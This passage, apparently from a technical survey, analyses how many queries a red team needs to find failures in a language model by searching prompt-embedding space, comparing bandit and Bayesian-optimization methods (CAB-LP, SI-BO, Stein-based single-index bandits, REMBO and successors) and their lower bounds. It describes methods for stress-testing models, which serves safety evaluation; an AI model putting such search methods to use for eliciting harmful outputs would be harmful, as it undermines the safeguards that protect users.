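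If the tester always gives the first phase a tenth of the budget, the regret grows in proportion to n, since a tenth of all queries are random. The regret also grows in proportion to n if the first phase always gets 5,000 queries, because the tilt and the loss per query stay the same however long the search runs. The first phase therefore has to grow with n, but more slowly than n.

Tyagi and colleagues choose f = (1/√k)·(log n / n)^(1/(k+2)), which makes the loss from the tilt equal to the loss from the grid search. Because the repeats grow as 1/f⁴, the first phase then takes on the order of n^(4/(k+2)) queries. For k = 1 or 2 this is not below n, so they accept a larger tilt, and the regret rises to n^(5/6) for k = 1 and n^(7/8) for k = 2. The method therefore has a weaker guarantee for one relevant direction than for three, where the regret is n^(4/5), even though a score with one relevant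 direction isn't harder to search.

### The conditioning parameter

The first phase learns nothing from places where the score is flat. Tyagi and colleagues measure this problem with the matrix

H = average of ∇r(x)∇r(x)ᵀ over the unit sphere.

They assume that its k-th largest singular value is at least some α > 0. This α is a lower limit on the average squared slope along the weakest relevant direction. If α is small, at least one relevant direction hardly shows up in the gradients.

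For k = 1, α is the average of g′(a·x)². If g(u) = u, the slope is 1 everywhere and α is 1 in any number of dimensions. If g(u) = u², as in the three-dimensional example, the slope is 2u and α is four times the average of u². The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so the average of u² along any one direction is 1/d. α is therefore 4/d, which is 1.33 for d = 3 and 0.005 for d = 768.

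An α of order 1/d is typical. Tyagi and colleagues cite a result that gives this order for smooth link functions whose gradient is zero at the centre of the space and which curve there in every relevant direction. When k is 2 or more, α always shrinks as d grows, because nearly all random points on a high-dimensional sphere are close to the centre along every relevant direction. Their gradients are then nearly the same and reveal little more than one direction. If α shrinks exponentially with d, as it can for scores that are flat almost everywhere, the guarantee also becomes exponential in d.

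### Reading the regret bound

For k of at least 3 and a large enough n, CAB-LP's regret is at most of the order

k¹³d²σ²(log n)⁴ / α⁶ · n^(4/(k+2)) + n^((k+1)/(k+2)) · (log n)^(1/(k+2)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term is the burn-in cost. It grows in proportion to the noise variance, and halving α multiplies it by 64, because weak slopes call for more base points and more repeats. The second term is the cost of searching the subspace. It doesn't contain d at all, and it is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case rate for a player who knows A from the start.

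When α is of order 1/d, the factor 1/α⁶ contributes d⁶, and the first term grows as d⁸, so doubling the ambient dimension multiplies it by 256. A regret bound is useful only if it is below n, since regret can't exceed n when scores are between 0 and 1. The next table shows how large n has to be before the first term falls below n, ignoring constants, logarithms and powers of k. The rows for k = 1 and 2 use the larger tilt.

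| Relevant directions (k) | First term | Rest of the regret | First term is below n when n exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d⁸ · n^(2/3) | n^(5/6) | d²⁴ |
| 2 | d⁸ · n^(1/2) | n^(7/8) | d¹⁶ |
| 3 | d⁸ · n^(4/5) | n^(4/5) | d⁴⁰ |
| 4 | d⁸ · n^(2/3) | n^(5/6) | d²⁴ |
| 10 | d⁸ · n^(1/3) | n^(11/12) | d¹² |

Even for d = 10, the smallest entry in the last column is 10¹². The constants are also large, since the proof sets p, the number of steps from each base point, to more than 16,000 times k(d + m + 1).

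These figures are upper bounds, so CAB-LP may need fewer queries, and so may other methods. A rough count suggests that the power of d is much too high. Suppose the tester steps both ways along each of the d axes at about d base points, which makes about 2d² points to test. For fixed k and α of order 1/d, repeating each point about σ²/(f⁴α²) times, or σ²d²/f⁴, keeps the noise and the curvature error within a tilt of f. The total would then grow as d⁴ rather than d⁸, which is still many queries for an embedding with hundreds of dimensions.

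### A Gaussian process in the second phase

*High-Dimensional Gaussian Process Bandits*, by Djolonga, Krause and Cevher, introduced a closely related algorithm, SI-BO, at about the same time. Its first phase is the same as CAB-LP's. The second phase fits a Gaussian process to the scores inside the estimated subspace and tests the point where the predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty is highest. This phase usually needs fewer queries than a grid search because a Gaussian process can make better use of smoothness.

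Their bound for noisy scores has a burn-in term of order k^11.5 · d⁷ · n^(4/5). For k = 3, this has the same power of n as CAB-LP's bound but a lower power of d. The first phase is the same in both, so the exact power of d evidently depends on the proof. Without noise, the burn-in falls to about k³d² queries, because the steps can be as small as the tester likes. An image classifier that reports its confidence comes close to this case, but a chatbot generally doesn't, even if it always chooses the most likely next token. That makes its answers repeatable, but the answer changes only in jumps, so a tiny step in the input will usually leave the score exactly as it was.

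A poor estimate of the subspace also distorts the function that the second phase searches. If k is 1 and the estimated direction is 60 degrees from the true one, moving from −1 to 1 along the estimated direction moves only from −0.5 to 0.5 along the true one. The second phase then can't reach a failure region that begins at 0.8 along the true direction, however many queries it has.

Djolonga and colleagues tested SI-BO on artificial functions that varied along only two unknown directions in a 100-dimensional space. Within about 3,500 queries, it achieved a lower average regret than a Gaussian process working in all 100 dimensions or in a random two-dimensional subspace. Its results changed little when they set k to 1 or 3 instead of 2. However, they had built the functions to fit SI-BO's assumption that only a few directions matter, and the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01, while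 a judge's scores for a chatbot's answers can be far noisier.

*High Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Supervised Dimension Reduction* (Zhang, Li and Su, 2019) replaces the first phase with sliced inverse regression. The method sorts the tested points by score, cuts the list into slices and computes the average input in each slice. It then takes the directions along which these averages differ most as its estimate. It needs no small steps, so it could work on a list of ordinary prompts with their scores. However, if the score is (a·x)² and the inputs are symmetric around zero, x and −x have the same score, so every slice averages to zero and the method cannot find the direction a.

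### One direction and Stein's identity

When k is 1, statisticians call r(x) = g(a·x) a single-index model. A tester can then estimate the direction a from randomly chosen inputs, without needing slopes or repeated tests. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Single Index Bandits*, applied this approach to bandits with unknown g.

Unlike in CAB-LP, the player in their problem receives K random points each round and has to choose one of them, and the regret compares that choice with the best of the K. A red team faces a similar problem when its generator proposes K prompts at a time and it can test only one.

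The method uses Stein's identity. Let the inputs come from a distribution with density q, and define S(x) = −∇log q(x), a list of d numbers that depends only on q. If y is the observed score, then

E[y·S(x)] = μ·a, where μ = E[g′(a·x)].

The proof uses integration by parts. Averaging g(a·x)·S(x) over the density q means integrating −g(a·x)∇q(x), and moving the gradient from q to g turns this into the average gradient of the score, which is μ·a. For a standard Gaussian, S(x) is x, so the tester multiplies each input by its score and averages the results. High-scoring inputs shift the average towards themselves, and these shifts cancel out in the irrelevant directions.

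For the same direction a = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), with an expected score of 0.5 + 0.2(a·x) and noise of standard deviation 0.2, the average converges to 0.2a, or (0.133, 0.133, 0.067). After 10,000 Gaussian inputs, its direction is typically within about two degrees of a.

Kang and colleagues show that, in general, the error shrinks as √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, which is about the best possible rate even when g is known to be a straight line. They cap extreme values of y·S(x) so that a few outliers can't dominate the average.

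The player's next step depends on whether g always increases. If it does, the player doesn't need to learn its shape, since the best of the K points is the one furthest along a. Kang and colleagues re-estimate a in rounds that double in length and get a regret of order d·K^(3/2)·√n. In their version for sparse directions, the number of nonzero entries in a replaces d. If g can both rise and fall, the player has to learn its shape as well. Their regret is then of order n^(3/4), which they prove only for Gaussian inputs.

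*Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* (Dey, Bhore and Ghosh, 2026) improves the regret rate from n^(3/4) to n^(2/3) and shows that this is the best possible rate in n. The algorithm first tests random points to estimate a. It then divides the line of positions along a into bins of width n^(−1/3). In each later round, it finds which bins the K points fall into and chooses among those bins with a standard bandit algorithm.

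The length of the first phase follows from the bin width. An error in a must not move a point by more than half a bin, so the errors in the entries of a may add up to no more than about n^(−1/3). After n₀ random tests they add up to about d/√n₀. Setting the two equal gives

n₀ ≈ d²·n^(2/3),

and the total regret is of the same order, up to logarithms. This is far below the powers of d in CAB-LP's bound, but n₀ is smaller than n only if n exceeds d⁶. For d = 10 that is already a million queries.

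In practice, Dey and colleagues stop the first phase once the estimate of a settles, a shortcut the proof does not cover. They tested this shortcut on artificial functions with d = 10 and 40,000 rounds, where the formula for n₀ gives about 117,000. For an easy quadratic function, the first phase took only 1.8 percent of the rounds. Increasing the dimension sixfold multiplied the regret by 2.3. On two real classification datasets, recast as bandit problems with 10,000 rounds, the first phase took between 21 and 29 percent of the rounds.

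The method based on Stein's identity fails when μ, the average slope, is zero. This happens for (a·x)² with inputs centred on zero, because the slopes on the two sides cancel. The stepping method works on this function because it uses each slope separately. A model that fails at both extremes of some property, such as on very short and very long prompts, could produce a function of this shape. Shifting the inputs to one side would make the average slope nonzero. Dey and colleagues leave open whether another technique can work when μ is zero.

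Computing S(x) also requires knowing the density q. Ma and Cai (2025), in *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards*, avoid this with a rank-based method that looks for the direction along which the order of the inputs agrees most often with the order of their scores. Its error is of order √(d/n), about the same as Stein's, but it requires that scores tend to rise along the direction. In their setting, a random input arrives in each round and the player chooses one of a few actions, each with its own relevant direction. A red team could use the method to decide which of several rewriting techniques to apply to a given prompt. For a Lipschitz link function and actions that are often nearly tied, the regret is about n^(2/3) + √(dn), so the ambient dimension d adds to the regret from learning the link function instead of multiplying it.

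### What a red team would have to know

Each method needs certain facts in advance and a certain kind of access to the model.

| Method | Points the tester must be able to test | What the tester must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped coordinates | Any point of the cube | An upper limit on k |
| CAB-LP | Random points and slightly shifted copies | k, n, the noise level, limits on slope and curvature, and α |
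| SI-BO | Random points and slightly shifted copies | k, n, the noise level and how smooth the score is |
| Stein's identity | Random draws from a fixed distribution | The density of the inputs, the noise level, and that k is 1 and the average slope isn't zero |
| Rank correlation | Random draws from a fixed distribution | That each action has one relevant direction, along which scores tend to rise |

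Some of these facts are easy to get. The tester sets n and can measure the noise level by repeating a few prompts. Guessing k somewhat too high does little harm, since Djolonga and colleagues state that SI-BO's guarantees still hold. Limits on slope and curvature are harder to get, because no finite number of tests can rule out a sharp jump between tested points.

CAB-LP uses the parameter α to decide how many base points to draw, but the natural way to estimate α is from the singular values of the gradient matrix, which a red team has only after the first phase. The team would have to start with a guess and extend the first phase if the weakest direction is barely distinguishable from the noise.

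For text, a tester with the model's weights can make the shifted copies by shifting the input vectors. A tester using a separate encoder can't, because hardly any real prompt has an embedding exactly one small step away from another's in a random direction. CAB-LP and SI-BO in their original form are therefore better suited to images, or to language models whose input layer the tester controls.

Stein's identity works with real prompts in principle, but it requires their density, which is unknown. Dey and colleagues suggest estimating it from logged data, which is hard in 768 dimensions. A density may not even exist. If embeddings of real text lie close to a set of much lower dimension, as Tsukagoshi and Sasano's measurements suggest, log q falls off very steeply away from that set, and S(x) is large and unstable. Compressing the embeddings first, as Zymet and colleagues did, makes the density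 easier to estimate but can discard the direction that matters. A tester who controls the input layer can instead draw inputs from a Gaussian distribution, whose density is known exactly. But most of those inputs correspond to no text, so the direction the search finds may not be the one along which real prompts fail.

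## Why a score with few directions can still be expensive to search

The powers of d in CAB-LP's guarantee may be too high, but no better proof can remove d altogether. A score that rises in a straight line along a single direction is enough to show this. Let

r(x) = a·x,

where a has length one and the tester can choose any point x within a distance of 1 from the origin. Here k is 1, and the best point is a itself. If the tester knew a up to its sign, a few queries would settle whether a or −a scores higher.

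Without that knowledge, the number of queries needed depends on d. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits*, consider scores with noise of standard deviation 1. For a linear score, the minimax regret over n queries, which is the lowest worst-case regret any algorithm can guarantee, is of order d√n, ignoring logarithms. This is below n only when n exceeds d², which is 589,824 queries for d = 768.

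A simple count gives the same number. If the tester makes N tests along each of the d axes, the error in each entry of a has a variance of 1/N, and the squared errors add up to about d/N. Since a has length one, the estimate is of little use until this total falls to about 1, which takes d tests on each of d axes, or d² in all. The number of tests needed is proportional to the noise variance, so a standard deviation of 0.2 would reduce it to about 24,000.

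Sparsity, where only k of the d entries of a are nonzero, does not always help. Suppose every test prompt combines one of 384 personas with one of 384 topics, and exactly one persona and one topic raise the failure score. Then d is 768 and k is 2. Even if the tester knew the right topic, finding the persona would be an ordinary bandit problem with 384 slot machines. In general, each of the k searches is at least as hard as a bandit with d/k machines, which has a worst-case regret of order √(nd/k) after n queries. Their combined regret is at least about √(kdn), the standard lower bound for sparse linear bandits. In the example, the average regret per query falls to 0.1 only after about 150,000 queries, ignoring constants.

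The grouped-coordinate method needed fewer queries because each query could set and test hundreds of coordinates at once, whereas a prompt with one persona and one topic tests only two.

The search may be harder for a tester who doesn't know k. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, proves that adapting to an unknown level of complexity raises regret by a polynomial factor, whereas the penalty in ordinary supervised learning is only logarithmic. The penalty is modest for a tester who only wants to identify the best option.

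### Burn-in cost

A straight line is a favourable shape because it has the same slope everywhere. Rajaraman and colleagues also study link functions that are nearly flat around zero, such as g(u) = u³. They define the burn-in cost as the number of queries needed to find a direction whose correlation with a is 1/2. (The correlation of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so 1/2 corresponds to 60 degrees.)

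For g(u) = u³, the burn-in takes on the order of d³ queries, or about 453 million for d = 768, even if the tester knows g. Regret grows in proportion to the number of queries n until n is about d³, hardly grows until n is about d⁴, and then grows as √n.

A random direction is almost perpendicular to the vector a. Its correlation with a is typically about 1/√d, or 0.036 for d = 768, so the score, which is the cube of that correlation, is about 0.000047. With noise of standard deviation 1, telling this score from zero takes about 453 million repeats.

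Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no choice of queries avoids this. They track how much information the scores can give about a. A query gives little information when its expected score is close to zero, and reaching a correlation of c takes information proportional to d·c². One query can therefore raise c² by at most about g(c)²/d. At the start, c² is about 1/d and g(c)² is about 1/d³, so each query adds at most about 1/d⁴, and doubling c² takes at least about d³ queries.

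The next table gives the length of the burn-in for several link functions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column is for a search based on upper confidence bounds (UCB), which always tests the point whose score could be highest given the data so far.

| Link function | Best possible order | d = 10 | d = 768 | UCB search, d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | d² | 100 | 589,824 | 589,824 |
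| u² | d² | 100 | 589,824 | 453 million |
| u³ | d³ | 1,000 | 453 million | 3.5 × 10^11 |
| u⁴ | d⁴ | 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^11 | 2.7 × 10^14 |

With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the figure of 453 million would fall to about 18 million.

### The two-stage search

The algorithm that achieves the best possible order for these functions builds a good direction from many weak ones. It draws random directions, each perpendicular to those it has kept, and keeps a new one if its correlation with a is at least 1/√d. About one in six meets this threshold. The sum of m kept directions, scaled to length one, has a correlation with a of at least √(m/d). For d = 768, 192 directions are enough to reach a correlation of 1/2.

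The difficult part is checking whether a new direction v is good enough. Testing v alone puts the search on the flat part of the cubic, where a correlation of 0.036 changes the score by only 0.000047. So the algorithm tests v in combination with the directions it already has. If these bring the search to a position of 0.25 along a, a further step of 0.036 raises the score from 0.0156 to 0.0234. This change is about 166 times larger, so detecting it takes about 27,000 times fewer repeats. For the cubic, finding the i-th direction takes on the order of d³/i² queries, so the first few directions account for most of the total.

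Once the correlation is high enough, the score is nearly linear around the algorithm's current position. In the second stage, the algorithm tests points slightly to either side of that position along each axis and estimates the direction a by least squares. Reaching a correlation of 1 − ε takes about d²/ε queries, as it would for a linear score. Rajaraman and colleagues also give a version of the first stage for players who don't know g, which takes nearly the same number of queries if g is continuous and always increases.

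A UCB search is slower because it tests a single direction that could still be a, since that direction would score 1 if it were right. But the direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to a, so the test falls on the flat part and reveals almost nothing. The search doesn't try mixing a partly correct direction with a new one, because a mixture can't have the highest possible score. For g(u) = u^p, Rajaraman and colleagues show that this raises the burn-in to at least order d^(p+1) tests, given an unlucky rule for breaking ties. Their proof covers a UCB method that fits a by least squares. It doesn't directly cover Gaussian-process searches, although many of those use the same principle.

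Choosing all the tests in advance also takes at least order d^(p+1) tests, so a tester who scores one large batch of prompts and then analyses the results does no better. For a straight-line score, choosing from a fixed pool of K prompts lowers the regret from d√n to about √(dn·log K), a factor of about seven for a million prompts in 768 dimensions. But for u² and steeper powers, Rajaraman and colleagues construct pools in which the burn-in still takes at least order d^p tests. The two-stage algorithm also needs to test mixtures of directions, which a pool of real prompts may not contain.

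### A score that is flat until a threshold

Many failure scores may be harder to search than a cubic. If a judge gives every harmless answer a score of 0, and the model fails only when a prompt is far enough along the relevant direction, the expected score is exactly flat over most of the space.

Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral (2010), in *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions*, use a function of this kind to show that a smooth score with a single relevant direction can still take many samples to search. Their link function, which has no jumps or corners, is 0 up to u = 1/2 and then rises as 8(u − 1/2)³ to 1 at u = 1. On the unit sphere, the score is positive only on a cap around a that covers an exponentially small share of the surface. They conclude that an algorithm that assumes only smoothness needs a number of samples exponential in d to tell such a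 function from one that is zero everywhere. Tyagi and colleagues, citing this result, put the number at about 2^d.

Mayer, Ullrich and Vybíral (2013) prove a precise version of this in *Entropy and sampling numbers of classes of ridge functions*. Suppose an algorithm receives a score of zero every time. Each choice depends only on the earlier scores, so the n points it will test are fixed in advance. If n is less than about 2^d, some direction a is far from all of them. A smooth score that is positive only close to a is zero at all n points, so the algorithm can't distinguish it from the score of a model that never fails.

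Approximating every such score to within a small fixed error takes at least 2^(d−2) queries. For d = 768, this is about 4 × 10^230. The bound holds even without noise, so repeating tests or using a more reliable judge would not help. Choosing each point based on earlier scores doesn't help either, because every score before the first failure is the same.

The exponent depends on where the failures begin. A cap that starts at a position of 0.87 covers very roughly 2^(−d) of the sphere, and a cap with a lower threshold covers more. To calculate the share for a threshold t, take a random point x on the unit sphere. The density of its position u = a·x is proportional to

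(1 − u²)^((d−3)/2),

which for large d is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The probability that u exceeds t is at most

exp(−d·t²/2).

For d = 768 and t = 0.3, the exponent is −34.6 and the bound is about 10^−15. Integrating the density gives a smaller probability, about 10^−17, so random sampling would take about 10^17 queries on average to find a failure. The threshold is less than a third of the way to the maximum, but it is more than eight standard deviations from the centre. Nearly one random point in five exceeds the same threshold in ten dimensions, and about one in 900 does in 100 dimensions.

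### Sampling in a cube

Random sampling worked easily in the earlier cube example because the failures depended on three of the cube's axes. Random points spread evenly along each axis, but not along a direction that mixes many axes.

Let each coordinate run from −1 to 1, and let every entry of a be either 1/d or −1/d, with signs unknown to the tester. The position a·x reaches its maximum of 1 only at the corner whose signs match those of a. At a random corner, about half the signs match, so the position is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, as on the sphere. In *The recovery of ridge functions on the hypercube suffers from the curse*, Doerr and Mayer (2019) prove that recovering scores of this general kind on the cube takes at least about e^(d/8) queries in the worst case, even for algorithms that choose points adaptively and at random. For d = 768, that is about 5 × 10^41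 queries.

The search is much easier if the tester knows the signs of the entries of a. The tester can then move along the diagonal towards the corner that matches those signs, which takes the position through its full range, and find where the score starts to change. Small steps from there give the entries of a, and about d queries are enough when there is no noise. For a text embedding, however, the tester would need to know whether raising each of the 768 numbers makes failure more or less likely.

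A few large entries in the vector a are less useful if their signs are unknown. Doerr and Mayer extend the diagonal method by searching over the signs of the largest entries, but their guaranteed error falls only as a power of log n until n is exponential in d.

### Grading the answers

The exponential lower bounds assume that the score is flat wherever a typical test point lies. A graded score violates this assumption if it distinguishes between acceptable answers. For a smooth link function whose slope at the centre of the space is at least a known amount, Mayer and colleagues recover the direction from d + 1 noise-free queries, one at the centre and one a small step along each axis. For d = 768, that is 769 queries, compared with more than 10^230 for the flat score.

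The number of queries needed still depends on d. With only d − 1 queries, at least one direction is always perpendicular to all the tested points, and the tester learns nothing about the score along it. If a few entries of a are much larger than the rest, methods from compressed sensing can reduce the number of queries to a multiple of log d. With noisy scores, the number rises to the order of d², as it does for a linear score.

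Grading only the failures doesn't help. Fornasier and colleagues' function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 above the threshold, but a search that never gets past the threshold gets only zeros. To be useful, the judge has to give a slightly higher score to a harmless answer that is closer to a harmful one. The size of this increase also matters, because Fornasier and colleagues show that if the first M derivatives of g are zero at the centre, the average squared slope α shrinks at least as fast as d^(−M).

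A pass/fail judge can also produce a graded expected score if the model samples its answers. One prompt may fail in 0.1 percent of runs and another in 0.2 percent, and the search can use that difference to choose a direction. But detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 12,000 runs of each prompt.

A sharp jump does not by itself make a score hard to search. Rajaraman and colleagues give an example in which the score is zero only in a very narrow band around the centre and jumps to a high value on one side and a low one on the other. The tester can move outwards along each axis and bisect to find the jump, whose location gives the corresponding entry of a. This takes about d·log(1/ε) queries for a band of half-width ε, or several thousand for d = 768 and ε = 0.001. A pass/fail boundary is very informative if it runs through the region where ordinary points lie.

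### Starting from a known failure

The lower bounds also assume that the tester starts with no information about a, so every direction is equally plausible. If the tester has a warm start, meaning a first point whose correlation with a is high enough for the score to be nearly linear around it, Rajaraman and colleagues' second stage can begin at once. The search then skips the burn-in and takes on the order of d²/ε queries.

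A weaker start can still save queries when the score isn't exactly flat. For the cubic, the first-stage formula implies that a search starting from a correlation of c needs about d²/c² queries. Starting at 0.1 instead of 0.036 reduces the number of queries by a factor of nearly eight, and starting at 0.3 reduces it by a factor of about 70.

When the score is exactly flat below the threshold, a partly correct start gives no such gradual benefit. If the threshold is 0.3, a point at 0.2 scores zero, just as a point at 0 does, and only a strong hint about which way to continue would help. The reliable warm start is a known failure, but even then, estimating the direction a to a correlation of 0.9 takes about 5.9 million queries for d = 768 and noise of standard deviation 1, or about 240,000 for a standard deviation of 0.2. A red team that only wants more failures like the one it has can skip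 this estimate and test nearby prompts. But if the model has several unrelated faults, one known failure may not help find the others.

### Gradients

A tester who has the model's weights can often compute the gradient of the score, so each query can return more than a single number. If only one direction a matters, the gradient at the centre is g′(0)·a, so one noise-free gradient gives the direction, which would otherwise take d + 1 queries to find. If k directions matter, the tester needs at least k gradients at suitably different points, but this number does not depend on d.

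The exponential lower bound still holds when the algorithm receives gradients as well as scores. The gradient is zero wherever the score is flat, so in those regions the algorithm still can't distinguish a model that fails only on a small cap from one that never fails. Gradients remove a factor of d only where the score has a slope.

Access to the weights also lets the tester replace the judge's flat verdict with a graded score, such as the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply. This probability can rise long before the model is likely to give that reply, but it is useful only if it rises along the direction that leads to real failures.

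### Prompts that already vary along the relevant direction

The spherical-cap calculation assumes that test points have the same small spread along every direction. Real prompts may vary much more along some directions than others. If their positions along the relevant direction are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.036, a threshold of 0.3 is three standard deviations from the centre, and about 0.13 percent of random prompts exceed it. The average number of queries needed to find a failure then falls from 10^17 to about 740.

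BlenderBot-3B failed on 0.8 percent of random prompts. If one roughly normal direction were responsible, the failure threshold would be 2.4 standard deviations from the mean. The exponential bounds clearly don't describe the search for a first failure in that model, but they could still apply to a rarer fault along a direction in which the prompts hardly vary.

Only a limited number of directions can have a large spread. If every embedding has length one, the variances along any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 100 of them can have a standard deviation of 0.1 or more. In 768 dimensions, the tester therefore relies on the relevant direction being close to the span of these few directions. The lower bounds don't assume this, because they allow the vector a to point anywhere.

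The direction also takes fewer queries to learn when the inputs are widely spread. The method based on Stein's identity has an error of order √(d/n), so it needs a number of queries proportional to d, while learning the straight-line score on the unit ball took a number proportional to d². The ball takes more queries because the same slope produces much smaller differences in score there. Random points in the ball have a standard deviation of about 1/√d along each direction, compared with 1 for standard Gaussian inputs.

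Even then, regret depends on d. In Ma and Cai's setting, the inputs already vary along the relevant direction, yet they prove that no method can achieve regret of a lower order than the n^(2/3) + √(dn) given earlier, ignoring logarithms. With d = 768 and 10,000 queries, the first term, from learning the link function, is about 460, and the second, from learning the direction, is about 2,800. The second term stays larger until n reaches about d³, or 453 million queries.

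## Searching a random low-dimensional slice of prompt space

CAB-LP and SI-BO can use the whole query budget to estimate the relevant directions. Choosing a low-dimensional slice of the embedding space at random and searching only inside it takes fewer queries. Hutter, Zoghi and colleagues (2013) proposed this method, called REMBO, in *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings*. REMBO searches the slice with Bayesian optimization, using a Gaussian process to choose each test.

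### Why a random slice can be enough

Suppose the expected score is r(x) = g(Ax), where the k rows of A are the relevant directions. REMBO draws a random matrix B with d rows and s columns, whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. It then tests only points of the form x = By, where y is a list of s numbers. The score inside the slice is

r(By) = g(ABy).

The matrix AB has k rows and s columns. If s is at least k, its rank is k with probability 1, so we can produce any combination of positions along the relevant directions by choosing a suitable y. The slice therefore contains a point with the same score as the best point in the full space, though it almost never contains that best point itself.

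In the model that fails on formal and long prompts, nearly every two-dimensional slice of the 768-dimensional space contains every combination of formality and length, so the tester doesn't need to know which directions matter. The amount of searching needed also doesn't depend on d. Hutter and colleagues tested REMBO on a function that depends on only two of a billion coordinates, and it did as well as it had with 25 coordinates.

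### What a bounded space changes

The argument does not bound y. A random slice is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so moving a short way along that direction can require moving a very long way inside the slice.

Suppose only one direction a matters and the search must stay within distance 1 of the origin. The position along a can reach 1 in the full space but only about √(s/d) in a random slice, because that is the typical length of the part of a that lies in the slice. The table gives this limit for a 768-number embedding and for a 50-token prompt of 51,200 numbers, the size used in an experiment described below.

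| Slice dimension s | Highest position along a, d = 768 | Highest position along a, d = 51,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

If failures begin at a position of 0.3, a typical slice of the 768-dimensional ball needs about 69 dimensions to touch the failure region, even though k is 1. The required slice dimension therefore still depends on the ambient dimension.

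REMBO was designed for a box, where each coordinate has its own limits. When a point of the slice falls outside the box, REMBO moves it to the nearest point inside by clipping each coordinate to its limits. If the relevant directions are coordinate axes, clipping doesn't change the objective value at the point REMBO is looking for, because that point's relevant coordinates are already within their limits and the others have no effect. For this case, Hutter and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − ε, such a point lies within a distance of (√k/ε)·‖x*‖ from the slice's origin, where x* holds the best values of the relevant coordinates.

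In practice, the search covers a smaller range than the theorem requires. With k = s = 2, this range missed the optimum in 13 of 50 runs. Splitting the same 500 queries among four independent slices lowers the chance of all four missing it to about 0.5 percent, and cut the average gap to the optimum from 0.74 to 0.0001. A single slice with s = 4 reduced the gap to 0.014.

Clipping causes more trouble when the relevant directions mix many coordinates, because it then changes a point's position along those directions. Letham, Calandra and colleagues (2020), in *Re-Examining Linear Embeddings for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, found that once s exceeds 2, nearly every point of REMBO's slice lies outside the box. The search therefore happens almost entirely on the box's surface, where clipping distorts the score so much that an ordinary Gaussian process fits it badly. On a 1,000-dimensional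 problem with six relevant coordinates, REMBO did worse than random search.

Their own method, ALEBO, tests only the points of the slice that lie inside the box. This removes the distortion but leaves a smaller region, which may not contain an optimum. For d = 100 and k = 6, they estimate the probability that the region contains one to be close to 0 at s = 6, one half at s = 12 and nearly 1 at s = 20. In a bounded space, the slice therefore needs two or three times as many dimensions as the score has relevant directions. This estimate assumes that those directions are coordinate axes.

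HeSBO, another successor, avoids clipping by assigning each coordinate at random to one of s groups, whose members all take the same value or its negative. This is close to the grouping method of Tyagi and Gärtner, except that HeSBO draws one grouping where they draw many. Six relevant coordinates all land in different groups out of twelve with probability

(12 · 11 · 10 · 9 · 8 · 7) / 12⁶ ≈ 0.22,

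which is the figure Letham and colleagues give for HeSBO's chance of containing an optimum.

A red team wouldn't know k, so it would also have to guess s. *Automated Random Embedding for Practical Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Effective Dimension* (2026) treats candidate values of s as the arms of a bandit and chooses among them during the search.

### Learning what matters during the search

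Other methods stay in the full space and use the scores to work out which coordinates matter. Most of them rely on the length scales of a Gaussian process. A length scale is roughly how far one must move along a coordinate before the score changes noticeably, so a coordinate with a very long length scale has almost no effect on the predictions.

SAASBO, which Eriksson and Jankowiak introduced in 2021, assumes at first that nearly all length scales are very long, and shortens one only when the scores justify it. It can therefore find a few relevant coordinates without a separate burn-in phase. It does not search for directions that mix coordinates, so it would treat formality as hundreds of relevant coordinates. It is also slow, because it averages over many possible sets of length scales instead of fitting one.

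Line search reduces each step to one dimension. LineBO, from 2019, draws a random line through the space, searches along it with a Gaussian process, and then repeats with a new line. It needs no estimate of k, but the score changes very little along most random lines because they are nearly perpendicular to the relevant directions. *Trajectory-Aware Best-Arm Identification for Local Search Allocation in Bayesian Optimization and Beyond* (Namura and Takemori, 2026) describes a 2025 successor, BOIDS, that uses the best points so far to choose its lines and combines these lines with low-dimensional slices.

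A plain Gaussian process makes no assumption about relevant directions, and for years researchers thought it useless above about 20 dimensions. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, trace the problem to the length scales. In a common version of the model, the correlation between the scores at x and y is

exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the length scale. For two random points in a cube with sides of length 1, the squared distance averages d/6. In six dimensions, a length scale of 0.5 therefore gives a correlation of about 0.14. In 768 dimensions, the same length scale gives about 10^−111, so a test at one point has no influence on the prediction at another. Hvarfner and colleagues let the typical length scale grow in proportion to √d. At 768 dimensions it is then about 5.7, and the correlation is 0.14 again.

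With this change, the plain method came first on three of five practical problems with 124 to 6,392 dimensions. SAASBO beat it on the 124-dimensional problem, and a subspace method beat it on one with 888 dimensions. On artificial functions with only four or six relevant coordinates, SAASBO was best on average and the plain method came second.

*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the model further, to Bayesian linear regression. With a linear model in a box, the next query always falls on the boundary, because both the prediction and its uncertainty can grow all the way to the edge. The method avoids this by first mapping the box onto a sphere, where all points are equally far from the centre. It matches or beats the best alternatives on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 dimensions, often with only about as many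 queries as dimensions, which is too few to determine even the slope at a single point.

### What the success of plain methods implies

These results show that a search can do well without an explicit low-dimensional model, but the scores may still depend on few directions, because some of the standard test problems have few important inputs. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) examined two of these problems in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*. They called an input secondary if it was at one end of its range in most of the best points, and dominant otherwise. About 31 of the 124 inputs were dominant in a car-design problem, and about 69 of 180 in a regression problem based on DNA data. Replacing the secondary inputs with random values worsened the results much less than replacing the dominant ones.

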